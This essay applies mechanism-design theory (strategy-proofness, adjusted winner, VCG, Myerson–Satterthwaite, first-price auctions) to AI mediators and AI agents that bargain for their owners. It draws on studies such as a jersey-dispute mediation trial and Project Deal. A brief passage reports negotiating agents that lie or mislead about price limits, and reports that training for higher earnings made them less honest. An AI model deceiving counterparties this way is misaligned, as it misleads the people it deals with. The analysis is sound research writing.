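Two people in a dispute will seldom let a random draw settle it. Mediators usually look for trades instead, in which each side concedes the issues it cares less about. To find these trades, a mediator needs to know how much each issue matters to each side, and usually has to ask.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a language model as a mediator in a role-played dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have four issues to settle: the refund (full, partial or none), whether the buyer's review stays up, whether the seller's review stays up, and who apologises.

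Before the chat, each side divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. The sellers were 164 people recruited online. GPT-4o played every buyer, always with 57 points on the refund, 16 on removing the seller's review, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. An AI mediated for 55 of the sellers and a person for 50, while 59 had no mediator. The 50 human mediators were novices recruited from the same site. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points and step in after any message. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided when to step in and GPT-5 wrote the message.

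The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It tended to offer specific packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the item and paid for shipping, while some human mediators said only that both sides would have to give something up. On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 after them, and their positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly with human mediators. A language model scored the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's on anger but hardly at all on fear and sadness, which also counted as negative emotions.

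The evidence on joint gains is weaker. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, leaving more to gain from a trade, sellers scored more points with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined points followed the same pattern, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

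The trial provides little evidence about whether people would lie to such a mediator, because sellers could earn up to $3 extra depending on how well the settlement served the points they had stated. Hale and Gratch did this so that sellers would pursue what they said they wanted. But it also meant that a seller who cared only about money had no true valuation to hide and had an incentive to state goals that were easy to meet.

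For example, such a seller could put all 100 points on getting the buyer's review removed. The buyer could give up that review, which is worth 14 points to the buyer, in exchange for a full refund, the removal of the seller's review and an apology. The buyer would score 86 and the seller 100. The average seller put 39 points on refusing a refund and 30 on getting the review removed, and would have scored about 30 from the same deal. To study lying, researchers would have to privately assign each seller fixed payoffs and let the seller choose what points to report to the mediator.

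### Issues as goods to divide

Economists would recognise this dispute as something close to a two-person exchange economy, in which two people divide fixed amounts of several goods. Each issue is a good, and a side's share of it, from 0 to 1, is how far the settlement goes that side's way. Hale and Gratch's scoring formula is then a linear utility function,

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …,

where w₁ is the number of points a side puts on the first issue and ℓ₁ is its share of that issue. The match is exact if every issue can be split and whatever one side gains on an issue the other side loses.

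Suppose the dispute has only two issues, the refund and the buyer's review, which the buyer wants to keep up and the seller wants removed. The buyer values the refund at 60 and the review at 40, while the seller values each at 50. Since the buyer cares relatively more about the refund than the seller does, a settlement is efficient only if the buyer gets the whole refund or the seller gets their way completely on the review. In any other settlement, the buyer could concede a little on the review in exchange for a little more of the refund, and both would gain.

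### Why one side must get everything

Hurwicz proved the first result about exchange economies in 1972. With two people and two goods, no strategy-proof and efficient rule can always leave both people at least as well off as they were at the start. Ju (2001), in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, describes how later authors strengthened this result. In 1979 Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin replaced the condition that neither person end up worse off with a much weaker one, that the rule not be dictatorial, but their proof relied on preferences that jump abruptly between nearly identical bundles. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved the impossibility for the well-behaved preferences that economists normally assume.

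*Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains of exchange economies* (Schummer, 1996) shows that a strategy-proof and efficient rule for two people must be dictatorial even if both people's preferences are linear. In an exchange economy, this means that one fixed person always gets all of every good. The result rules out a strategy-proof, efficient and non-dictatorial mediator that works with points, which Zhou's result had left possible because points can express only very simple preferences.

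Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, a doctoral thesis, gives a short proof for two goods. Applied to the refund and the review, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Consider all the pairs of reports in which the buyer gives the refund relatively more weight than the seller does. The efficient settlements then form a single path. The buyer has nothing at one end, gains more and more of the refund along the way, and after getting all of it gains more and more of the review. Every buyer wants to be further along this path and every seller wants the opposite, whatever their exact weights. If changing one person's report moved the settlement along the path, that person would gain from misreporting in one of the two cases. A strategy-proof rule must therefore choose the same settlement, x, for all these pairs.

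2. By the same argument, the rule must choose a single settlement, x′, for all the pairs in which the seller gives the refund relatively more weight.

3. Now suppose both people have the same weights. Their points then always add up to 100, so one person's gain is the other's loss. Either of them could bring about x or x′ by shifting their report slightly, so honesty must give each of them at least as much as x and x′ would. With a fixed total, this is possible only if both are indifferent between x, x′ and what the rule gives them.

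4. Step 3 applies to every possible weighting, and two settlements can be equally good under every weighting only if they are identical. So x and x′ are the same settlement and lie on both paths. Only two settlements do: the buyer gets everything, or the seller does.

Schummer notes that four weightings are enough for the proof but three are not. Suppose a form lets each side say only that the refund matters twice as much as the review, that the two matter equally, or that the review matters twice as much. The mediator gives the buyer the refund and the seller the review whenever this is efficient, and otherwise gives the buyer the review and the seller the refund. If each person's true weighting is one of the three on the form, this rule is efficient and neither person can gain by lying.

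Real people's preferences would often fall between the answers on the form. A buyer who weights the refund at 60 and the review at 40, and a seller who weights them at 70 and 30, would both answer that the refund matters twice as much as the review. The buyer would get the refund, worth 60, and the seller would get the review, worth 30. If the buyer had instead kept the review up and taken 40% of the refund, the buyer would have had 64 and the seller 42. The form still gives nobody a reason to lie, but the settlement is no longer efficient.

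### Where real disputes differ from the model

Schummer extends the theorem to any number of goods, and to any larger set of preferences that includes the linear ones, as long as people always want more of everything. A mediator therefore faces the same impossibility if it also has to serve people with more realistic preferences, such as those who care less about each further dollar of refund.

The theorem can fail if the mediator knows that only certain preferences are possible. In one of Ju's examples, two people who dislike risk share a sum that is the same whatever happens, and they agree on the probability of each event. An equal split is then always efficient, and it is strategy-proof because it ignores what they report. In most disputes, the parties' preferences and beliefs are less alike.

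Some issues in the jersey dispute also fit the model badly. The theorem assumes that people can divide everything, but a review stays up or comes down, and the refund comes in only three sizes. Mediators can sometimes make an issue divisible, for instance by having both sides rewrite their reviews, as the AI proposed in some disputes. The two sides' interests also aren't always opposed, since both can apologise.

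People in a dispute may also care about more than the listed issues. In one of the human-mediated chats, the buyer and seller had both accepted a full refund for the returned jersey, but the talks failed over the reviews and an apology. Of the 164 disputes, 87 ended when one side walked away, although the seller then had no chance of a bonus.

Other settlements involve things the parties share and cannot divide. Schummer (1999), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency for Small Domains of Preferences over Public Goods*, considers two people who can split a sum of money or spend part of it on something both will use. For example, two neighbours might split an insurance payment or put some of it towards a new fence. If each values money and the fence linearly, a strategy-proof and efficient rule is again dictatorial. One neighbour either keeps the whole payment or has all of it spent on the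 fence, whichever they prefer.

Schummer uses this small case to prove the same result for several shared goods, and then for lotteries over shared outcomes. The lottery result covers Gibbard's result on rules that are efficient before the draw and Hylland's extension of it to rules that also use how strongly people feel, so both follow from cases as simple as the fence.

With more than two people, some efficient and strategy-proof rules aren't dictatorial, but they are hardly fairer. Momi (2017) proves in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* that if there are at least as many goods as people, any such rule always gives everything to one person, although who that is may depend on what people report.

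### Adjusted winner and a nine-point lie

A mediator that wants to be fair and efficient therefore has to accept some lying. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's adjusted winner procedure is a well-known method of this kind. According to Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, people have used it in divorce settlements, and New York University patented it and licensed it to a law firm. It works as follows:

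1. Each side divides 100 points among the issues.
2. Each issue goes to the side that put more points on it.
3. The side that is now ahead hands over issues, or parts of them, until both have the same number of points. It starts with the issue on which the ratio between the two sides' points is closest to even.

If both sides report honestly, the result is efficient, gives them equal points and splits at most one issue. Neither side would rather have the other's share. Aziz and colleagues prove that no other procedure always produces an efficient result with equal points and at most one split issue.

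In the two-issue dispute, the buyer first wins the refund, worth 60 points to the buyer, and the seller wins the review, worth 50 to the seller. The buyer then gives the seller a share t of the refund such that 60(1 − t) = 50 + 50t, so t = 1/11 and each side ends up with 54.5 points. The table shows what happens when one or both misreport.

| Buyer reports | Seller reports | Buyer's share of the refund | Who wins the review | Buyer truly gets | Seller truly gets |
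|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 (true) | 50, 50 (true) | 91% | Seller | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| 60, 40 (true) | 59, 41 | 84% | Seller | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| 60, 40 (true) | 61, 39 | 17% | Buyer | 50.4 | 41.3 |
| 51, 49 | 59, 41 | 9% | Buyer | 45.5 | 45.5 |

The seller gains 3.4 points by exaggerating their interest in the refund. They still win the review but now appear to value it at only 41 points, so the buyer has to give back more of the refund to equalize the two sides' points. The settlement is still efficient because the seller gets their way completely on the review. It is less fair, but the mediator can't detect this because each side has exactly 50.4 points according to the reported values.

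If the seller had exaggerated by two more points, they would have won the refund but lost the review, and ended up worse off than by being honest. If the buyer also lies, by playing down the refund, each side gets most of an issue it doesn't value above the other, and both fall to 45.5 points. Honesty would have protected them, because this procedure always gives an honest person at least half of their own points.

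A liar therefore needs a good idea of the other side's points. Aziz and colleagues show that when both sides know each other's valuations and the procedure breaks ties suitably, there are always stable reports, meaning ones that neither side would want to change. The resulting settlements are efficient by people's true valuations and achieve at least three quarters of the best possible total value. With ordinary tie-breaking, there may be no stable reports, but there are always nearly stable ones, in which one side is honest and the other copies the honest side's points almost exactly.

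An AI mediator might unintentionally help people do this. Hale and Gratch's AI could see both sides' points and often suggested trade-offs, which could give each side clues about what the other would give up. Hale and Gratch did not examine whether sellers picked up such clues.

### Allowing small gains from lying

If exact strategy-proofness leaves one side with nothing, a designer might hope to do better by allowing small gains from lying. Schummer's 1999 working paper *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, which led to a 2004 journal article, studies this approach for two people, two goods and linear preferences. It assumes that people won't bother to lie when they have little to gain. It measures gains in goods to avoid comparing utilities. For example, a rule might allow lies that are worth no more to the liar than an extra tenth of the refund.

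With that limit, an efficient rule must always give one side at least 80% of the refund, though the review may go either way. Schummer describes the most equitable rule. In the version that favours the buyer, the seller gets a fifth of the refund and nothing else, unless the buyer gives the refund relatively more weight than the seller does. In that case, the rule picks the efficient settlement that the buyer likes exactly as much as getting everything except a tenth of the refund.

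In the running example, the buyer values everything except a tenth of the refund at 94 points. The buyer gets the whole refund and 85% of the review, which is also worth 94 points to them, and the seller gets 7.5 points. A lie could gain the buyer at most 6 points, the value of a tenth of the refund. The seller does much better when the buyer cares almost only about the refund. If the buyer's weights were 95 for the refund and 5 for the review, the seller would get the whole review and a small part of the refund, for a total of 52.4 points.

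Averaged over all possible weightings, the weaker side gets about 18 points out of 100. If a lie may gain as much as a tenth of either issue, another of Schummer's rules raises the average to about 34. Exact strategy-proofness would leave the weaker side with 0, so tolerating small gains from lying makes the outcome considerably more equitable. The rules still favor one side, however, and 34 points is well below the 50 that adjusted winner guarantees to an honest person.

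The premise that people ignore small gains from lying is also less reliable than it used to be. Schummer suggests that they may ignore them because gathering information and calculating take effort, or because they dislike dishonesty. An AI adviser does most of the calculating for them.

Capping a liar's gain also doesn't cap the other side's loss. Suppose the buyer's true weights are 90 and 10, the seller's are 10 and 90, and they use adjusted winner. Honest reports give each of them 90 points. If the buyer reports 11 and 89, the buyer gains 4.4 points and the seller loses 39.7.

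### Paying the other side to misreport

One person could also pay the other to lie. In *Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000), a rule is bribe-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting alone and no two people can both gain when one pays the other to misreport.

Suppose a mediator lets the seller decide whether the seller's review of the buyer stays up. This rule is strategy-proof. But if keeping the review is worth $5 to the seller and removing it is worth $50 to the buyer, the buyer can pay the seller $20 to ask for its removal, and both are better off.

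Schummer proves that if people can have a wide enough range of preferences, the only bribe-proof rules are constant ones, which give the same result whatever people report. The reason is easiest to see when the number of outcomes is limited. If a person's report can change the outcome, there must be some preferences at which that person is indifferent between the old outcome and the new one. Anyone else who prefers one of the two can then pay that person a tiny amount to make the report that produces it. The rule is bribe-proof only if nobody else ever cares which outcome happens, and a wide range of preferences rules that out.

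The median rule is an exception when everyone's loss equals the distance between the outcome and their favourite point. Moving the median then increases the median person's loss by at least as much as it reduces anyone else's, so no bribe is worthwhile. The exception disappears once some people care more strongly than others. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, later proved the constancy result under weaker conditions. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2015), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, constructed one of the few bribe-proof rules that respond to what people report, for a restricted set of preferences.

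These results describe a worst case, in which people know each other's preferences and trust each other to keep the bargain. Schummer cites work by Jacques Crémer showing that some mechanisms resist collusion between two people who don't know each other's preferences.

A bribe between the two parties is also less troubling when the settlement affects only them, since both gain and a mediator might even have suggested the payment. It matters more when the settlement affects outsiders. For example, if the seller pays the buyer to withdraw an accurate review, future customers lose a warning.

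### A mediator that either side may refuse

Hale and Gratch's AI could only make suggestions, and either side could walk away. The conversation was still a game form of the kind that Gibbard studied, because accepting and refusing are moves in it and its outcome is either a particular settlement or no deal. The theorems can therefore apply even though the mediator decides nothing.

The right to refuse changes which rules are possible. If there is no deal in the two-issue dispute, the seller keeps the money and the buyer's review stays up, which is worth 50 points to the seller and 40 to the buyer. Neither would accept a settlement that gave them nothing. The only strategy-proof and efficient rules give one side nothing, so the right to refuse protects the weaker party but rules out all of these rules. This is essentially Hurwicz's theorem of 1972. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy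 proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, note that Shigehiro Serizawa extended it in 2002 to any number of people and goods.

Letting the parties reject the mediator's proposal doesn't remove the reward for lying. Suppose the mediator uses the adjusted winner procedure. If the seller lies by reporting 59 and 41, the proposal gives the buyer 50.4 points. The buyer would get only 40 by walking away, so they have good reason to accept.

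Being able to refuse also reduces the seller's loss from a lie that goes too far. The seller who reported 61 and 39 would get 41.3 from the proposal, but can now turn it down and keep 50. If both sides lie, as in the last row of the table, the seller gets an offer of 45.5 and rejects it. The dispute then ends without a deal, although honest reports would have given each side 54.5.

If the mediator makes a new proposal after each refusal, refusing becomes another way to misreport. A buyer who is content with an offer can refuse it in the hope of a better one.

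A mediator can give people no reason to lie and still let either of them refuse a deal if it gives up efficiency. For example, it could commit in advance to a single proposal, such as a 90% refund in return for removing the review, which takes effect only if both accept. The buyer would get 54 points and the seller 55, so both would accept. Neither could gain by lying, because the only possible outcomes are this deal and no deal.

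Schummer's thesis covers a related case, where two people each receive one of two objects and can also divide some money. It shows that only three kinds of rule are strategy-proof: those that always give the same result, those that let one person choose between two fixed allocations, and those that keep a fixed status quo unless both people prefer one fixed alternative. Barberà and Jackson's *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (1995) shows that when goods are divisible, a strategy-proof rule can also let people trade in proportions set in advance, but such rules are inefficient too.

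A fixed proposal will sometimes miss a good deal. If the buyer gave 52 points to the refund and 48 to keeping the review up, a 90% refund would be worth only 46.8 points to them, so they would refuse to remove the review in exchange for it. A 97% refund would have suited both sides. A mediator could find that deal by adapting its proposal to each side's points, but this would again give both sides a reason to misreport them. Tailoring proposals to the parties is much of what makes an AI mediator useful.

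## AI agents that bargain over prices for their owners

A second-hand sale depends on the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and each person prefers to keep their limit private. When AI agents haggle for both sides, each owner decides what to tell their agent, and the agents turn those instructions into a price or no deal. The two agents and the marketplace they use therefore act together as a mediator. The mediator's designer can also use payments to reward honesty, which was not possible in the last section's model of exchange without money.

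### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such agents on real belongings. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without checking with their owners.

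Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants learned which one after filling in a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

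The stronger model got better prices. Among 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

Participants didn't notice the difference between the models' results. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. If people can't tell whether their agent did well, they will also struggle to learn from experience whether lying to it would have helped.

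### Did it pay to ask for more?

Some owners wanted tough bargaining, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Claude later read all the interviews and judged which owners had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from sellers who had asked for it sold for roughly $6 more than other people's, but these sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average.

Sellers had given both an asking price and a minimum, so Anthropic could check how much of the gap between the two each agent captured. By that measure, the effect of aggressive instructions shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more or less likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

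Taken at face value, the results show that each extra dollar on the asking price was associated with about 23 cents more on the sale price, with no detectable loss of sales. Agents would produce roughly this pattern if they started from their owners' numbers and met somewhere in between, and owners in such a market can gain by overstating. The tough talk seems to have added little to the effect of the asking price.

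This does not test manipulation, because nobody knows what the items were worth to their sellers. People with better things to sell would ask more and get more without exaggerating. The sellers also chose for themselves whether to be aggressive. And an asking price is only an opening offer, so a seller whose true minimum is $40 can ask for $60 without lying to their agent, but would be lying if they gave $55 as their minimum.

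Parallel markets would be a good way to test whether sellers earn more by overstating their minimum price. Researchers could assign each seller a private minimum, list the same item in two markets with the true minimum and in two with an inflated one, and compare the earnings, counting lost sales as zero.

Simulations give some indication of what such a test might find. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, each with a private limit price. The model that won the largest share of the gains also had the highest rate of deals. It opened far from its limit and then conceded. The models differed in other ways, so its opening offers may not explain all of its success.

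An agent that bluffs well gives its owner less reason to lie to it, because the agent does the misreporting on the owner's behalf. A seller whose minimum is $40 can tell the agent so and leave it to open at $60. If the seller claims a minimum of $55 instead, the agent may turn down an offer of $50 that the seller would gladly have taken.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found plenty of this second kind. Its agents bargained over groceries, and another model scored how honest they were about their limits, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 4 meant full helpfulness. Agents that had both sides' limits when the other side didn't averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Training agents to earn more made them less honest, and a buyer and seller trained together achieved less total welfare than untrained agents.

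### Charging people for the effect of their reports

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a standard way in economics to keep people from gaining by bluffing when payments are possible. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person whatever their report cost the others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to choose one of three plans and honestly report what each plan is worth to them.

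| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60 | $30 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $20 | $50 |
| Carla | $20 | $40 | $0 |
| Total | $80 | $90 | $50 |

Plan B wins. Without Ben, plan A would have won by $80 to $70, so Ben's report cost the other two $10 and he pays $10. Carla pays $10 for the same reason. Ana pays nothing, because B would have won without her.

Ana would have preferred A, and she could make it win by claiming that it is worth $75 to her. Ben and Carla would then get $20 of value instead of $60, so she would owe $40. That would leave her with $20, instead of the $30 she would have had if she had been honest.

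The general formula shows why this always works. Person i pays

hᵢ(the others' reports) − (the others' total reported value for the chosen outcome),

where hᵢ can be any function that ignores person i's own report. What person i ends up with is their own value plus the others' reported value, minus hᵢ. They can't change hᵢ, so they want the mediator to maximise the sum of their own true value and the others' reports, and it does exactly that if they are honest. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because an outcome now includes the payments, and the mechanism can assume that everyone would rather pay less. That excludes a great many rankings.

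If the mediator shared out the $20 that Ben and Carla paid, Ana would have a reason to lie. An equal three-way split would give her $6.67. If she claimed that A is worth $69 to her, B would still win, but Ben and Carla would each pay $19 and her share would rise to $12.67. A strategy-proof mediator has to keep such payments away from the people whose reports affect them, perhaps by giving the money to a charity that none of them cares about.

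According to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont first showed in 1979 that a rule can't in general be efficient and strategy-proof and also balance its budget. They had already proved that, when people may have any values, every efficient and strategy-proof rule must use charges of the form above. Holmstrom (1979) extended this result to many smaller domains. A designer can therefore choose only the functions hᵢ, and in many settings no choice of them makes the charges sum to zero.

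A sale between two people shows why the two charges cannot always cancel out. Let v be the item's value to the buyer and c the lowest price the seller would accept. The gain from trade is v − c if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For the charges to always cancel out, this gain would have to equal h₁(c) + h₂(v), where h₁ depends only on c and h₂ only on v. Suppose one pair has v = 1 and c = 0, for a gain of 1, and another has v = 0 and c = 1, for a gain of 0. If the two buyers swap sellers, both pairs gain 0. The total gain would have to equal h₁(0) + h₁(1) + h₂(0) + h₂(1) both before and after the swap, but it is 1 before and 0 after.

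The problem is milder with more people. The mediator can then return part of the money by basing each person's refund only on what the others reported, though this doesn't help when only two people are trading a bike. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) concludes that Green and Laffont's result is not too restrictive in large groups.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

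In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) replaced strategy-proofness with a weaker requirement, that honesty be each trader's best policy on average when the other trader is honest. They showed that even this requirement is incompatible with efficiency.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns one seller with a single indivisible item and one buyer. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each trader knows their own figure but only the probabilities for the other's. Every figure within each trader's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both traders are risk-neutral. Under these conditions, no mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless someone expects to lose by taking part or an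 outsider puts in money.

By the revelation principle, the theorem covers the equilibria of every bargaining procedure, including a conversation of any length between two AI agents. Even agents that bargain flawlessly for their owners will sometimes fail to reach a deal that both owners wanted. A seller with a low cost can pretend to have a high one, and a buyer who values the item highly can pretend to value it less. To keep both honest, the mechanism has to give each of them at least as much as they would gain by pretending, and those two amounts add up to more than the trade creates.

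Some bargaining situations fall outside the theorem's assumptions. For example, if the seller's cost is always either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and gives nobody a reason to lie. The grocery experiments also fall outside the theorem. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum price was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 would have suited every pair, so the agents' misleading bluffs about rice were unnecessary.

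Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can become possible if the traders dislike risk enough, or if the value they place on money depends strongly on their wealth. Competition also helps. Gresik and Satterthwaite find in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that, under the best possible mechanisms, expected inefficiency shrinks as the number of traders grows. A marketplace for thousands of identical phones should therefore lose much less to inefficiency than one for unique, hand-painted pictures.

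### One sale under three rules

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 means $100. Trade is worthwhile half the time, and the average gain in those cases is 1/3, so the highest possible expected gain is 1/6.

The simplest rule fixes a price of 1/2 in advance and lets the buyer and seller trade if both agree. Neither can gain by lying, since what they say doesn't affect the price. They trade a quarter of the time, with an average combined gain of 1/2 per trade, so the expected gain is 1/8. No other fixed price does better. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, prove that prices posted in advance are essentially the only trading rules that give both sides a dominant strategy. Their result assumes that the seller receives everything the buyer pays. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms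 with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a rule that beats every fixed price by sometimes charging the buyer more than the seller receives.

Under the second rule, the buyer and seller simultaneously name a bid and an ask, and they trade halfway between the two if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Both now have a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, a seller who values the item at c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The expected gain from trade is 9/64, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary, unsubsidised way of bargaining can do better in this example.

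Under the third rule, VCG, the buyer and seller trade whenever the buyer's reported value, v, is higher than the seller's reported cost, c. The buyer pays c and the seller receives v. An outsider has to make up the difference, v − c, which is the whole gain from the trade.

| Rule | They trade when | Expected gain | Share of the best | Is honesty always best? | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
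| Fixed price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 1/8 | 75% | Yes | 0 |
| Splitting the difference | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | No | 0 |
| VCG | v ≥ c | 1/6 | 100% | Yes | 1/6 |

Two particular sales show how the losses differ.

| Buyer's value and seller's cost | Fixed price of $50 | Splitting the difference | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 and $45 | They trade | Bid $45, ask $55, no trade | Buyer pays $45, seller gets $55 |
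| $90 and $60 | The seller refuses | Bid $68, ask $65, they trade at $67 | Buyer pays $60, seller gets $90 |

Splitting the difference does better overall than a fixed price, even though both sides misstate their limits. Their bluffing prevents only deals with little to gain, while a fixed price can prevent a valuable deal if both sides' limits are above it or both are below it.

By the revelation principle, a mediator could bluff on the traders' behalf, so that each trader would do best by being honest as long as the other was honest too. The gain would still be 9/64, because the mediator would still have to refuse every deal worth less than 1/4.

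Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that fully efficient, voluntary trade in this example requires an outside subsidy of at least 1/6. Charging each trader an entry fee of 1/12 would raise the money, and honesty would still be best because the fee doesn't depend on reports. But a buyer with value v expects to gain only v²/2 from VCG, so any buyer who values the item at less than about $41 would expect to lose by entering and would stay away. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* notes that a well-known family of efficient, budget-balanced mechanisms, in which honesty is an equilibrium, may also leave some people expecting a loss.

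A company that runs an AI marketplace may also want a profit. In the same example, the most profitable broker arranges a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The broker sells to the buyer at c + 1/2 and buys from the seller at v − 1/2, so neither can gain by lying. The expected gain from trade falls to 1/12, half the maximum, and the broker keeps half of this smaller gain.

### Would openness help?

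Some AI agents reveal their price limits unprompted, but this does not necessarily avoid the difficulties of bargaining. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. The seller's agent then asked for $75 for one that needed repairs, and they settled on $65.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how sharing information affects auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all played by copies of the same model. In one version, the agents knew only who valued the item more and whose costs were lower. In another, they knew everyone's exact figures. With exact figures, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains from trade, down from 94.6%, and Grok 4.7 agents achieved 62.1%, down from 97.4%. Sellers asked for higher markups over their costs and buyers mostly offered less, so trades that would have benefited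 both sides fell through.

Exact information helped some models when they swapped goods directly. It also led to nearly the best possible result when a mediator tried to maximise the total gain and both agents could refuse its proposal. But the researchers supplied the true figures in that version. If a mediator has to ask the owners for them, the owners have the same incentive to lie as before.

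### First-price auctions and the price of anarchy

A designer who accepts some bluffing can use the price of anarchy to measure how much welfare it might lose. This is the welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare. Splitting the difference has an equilibrium in which the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own number. The price of anarchy is therefore 0%, even though the equilibrium people hope for achieves 84%.

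Auctions with several bidders are safer. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, October 2026) analyses markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Each agent's value is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so every bidder has a reason to bid below its value. This reduces welfare only when bidders lower their bids by different amounts. If an agent with a value of 10 bids 6 and an agent with a value of 8 bids 7, the agent with the lower value wins, and welfare is 80% of the best possible.

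The known guarantees depend on what the market looks like:

| Assumption about the bidders | Welfare in any equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | At least 63% |
| At least two always have values of half the expected top value or more | At least 82% |
| Their values are independent | At least 86.5% |

The 82% figure is new and follows from a more general bound, which approaches 100% as the runner-up's guaranteed value approaches the expected top value. A strong rival forces the leader to bid high, which makes it harder for a weak agent to win.

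Trivedi and colleagues also simulated a market with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts. It achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare in a typical equilibrium and 98.8% in one they had steered towards inefficiency. In a market of one strong general model and three weak specialists, the welfare loss rose to 5.1%, and replacing one specialist with a second general model reduced it to 0.8%. An algorithm computed the bids from the models' past accuracy and costs, so the simulation doesn't show how language models would bid on their own.

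In a second-price auction, which is VCG for a single item, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so nobody has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. But bidders have to trust the platform to report the runner-up's bid truthfully, and the format is vulnerable to collusion. When a few percent of welfare is at stake, it seems sensible to give up truthfulness for a rule that everyone can check. This reasoning is weaker for the sale of a single bike, where the seller also has private information and there may be no second buyer.

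### When payments are the wrong tool

VCG picks the outcome for which people would pay the most in total, and this matches social welfare only if a dollar matters about equally to everyone. If Carla is much poorer than Ana, her $40 for plan B may reflect a stronger need than Ana's $60 for plan A. If Carla has only $5, she can't pay a $10 charge, and the rule no longer works as designed. Project Deal largely avoided this problem by giving everyone the same budget for cheap goods. Where budgets differ, richer people could outbid others and also pay for the stronger agent.

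Taking points from people deters nobody if the points have no use after the dispute. Equal budgets of such points seem fairer than money, but they leave the mediator with the same problem as exchange without money. Points that people can save for later disputes would keep some value, at least among people who expect to meet again.

Payments can also spoil the outcome people are trying to reach. A group using the Habermas Machine wants a statement its members endorse, but if they had to pay for influence, the statement would reflect who paid. In the jersey dispute, an apology would probably mean less to the seller if the seller had paid for it.

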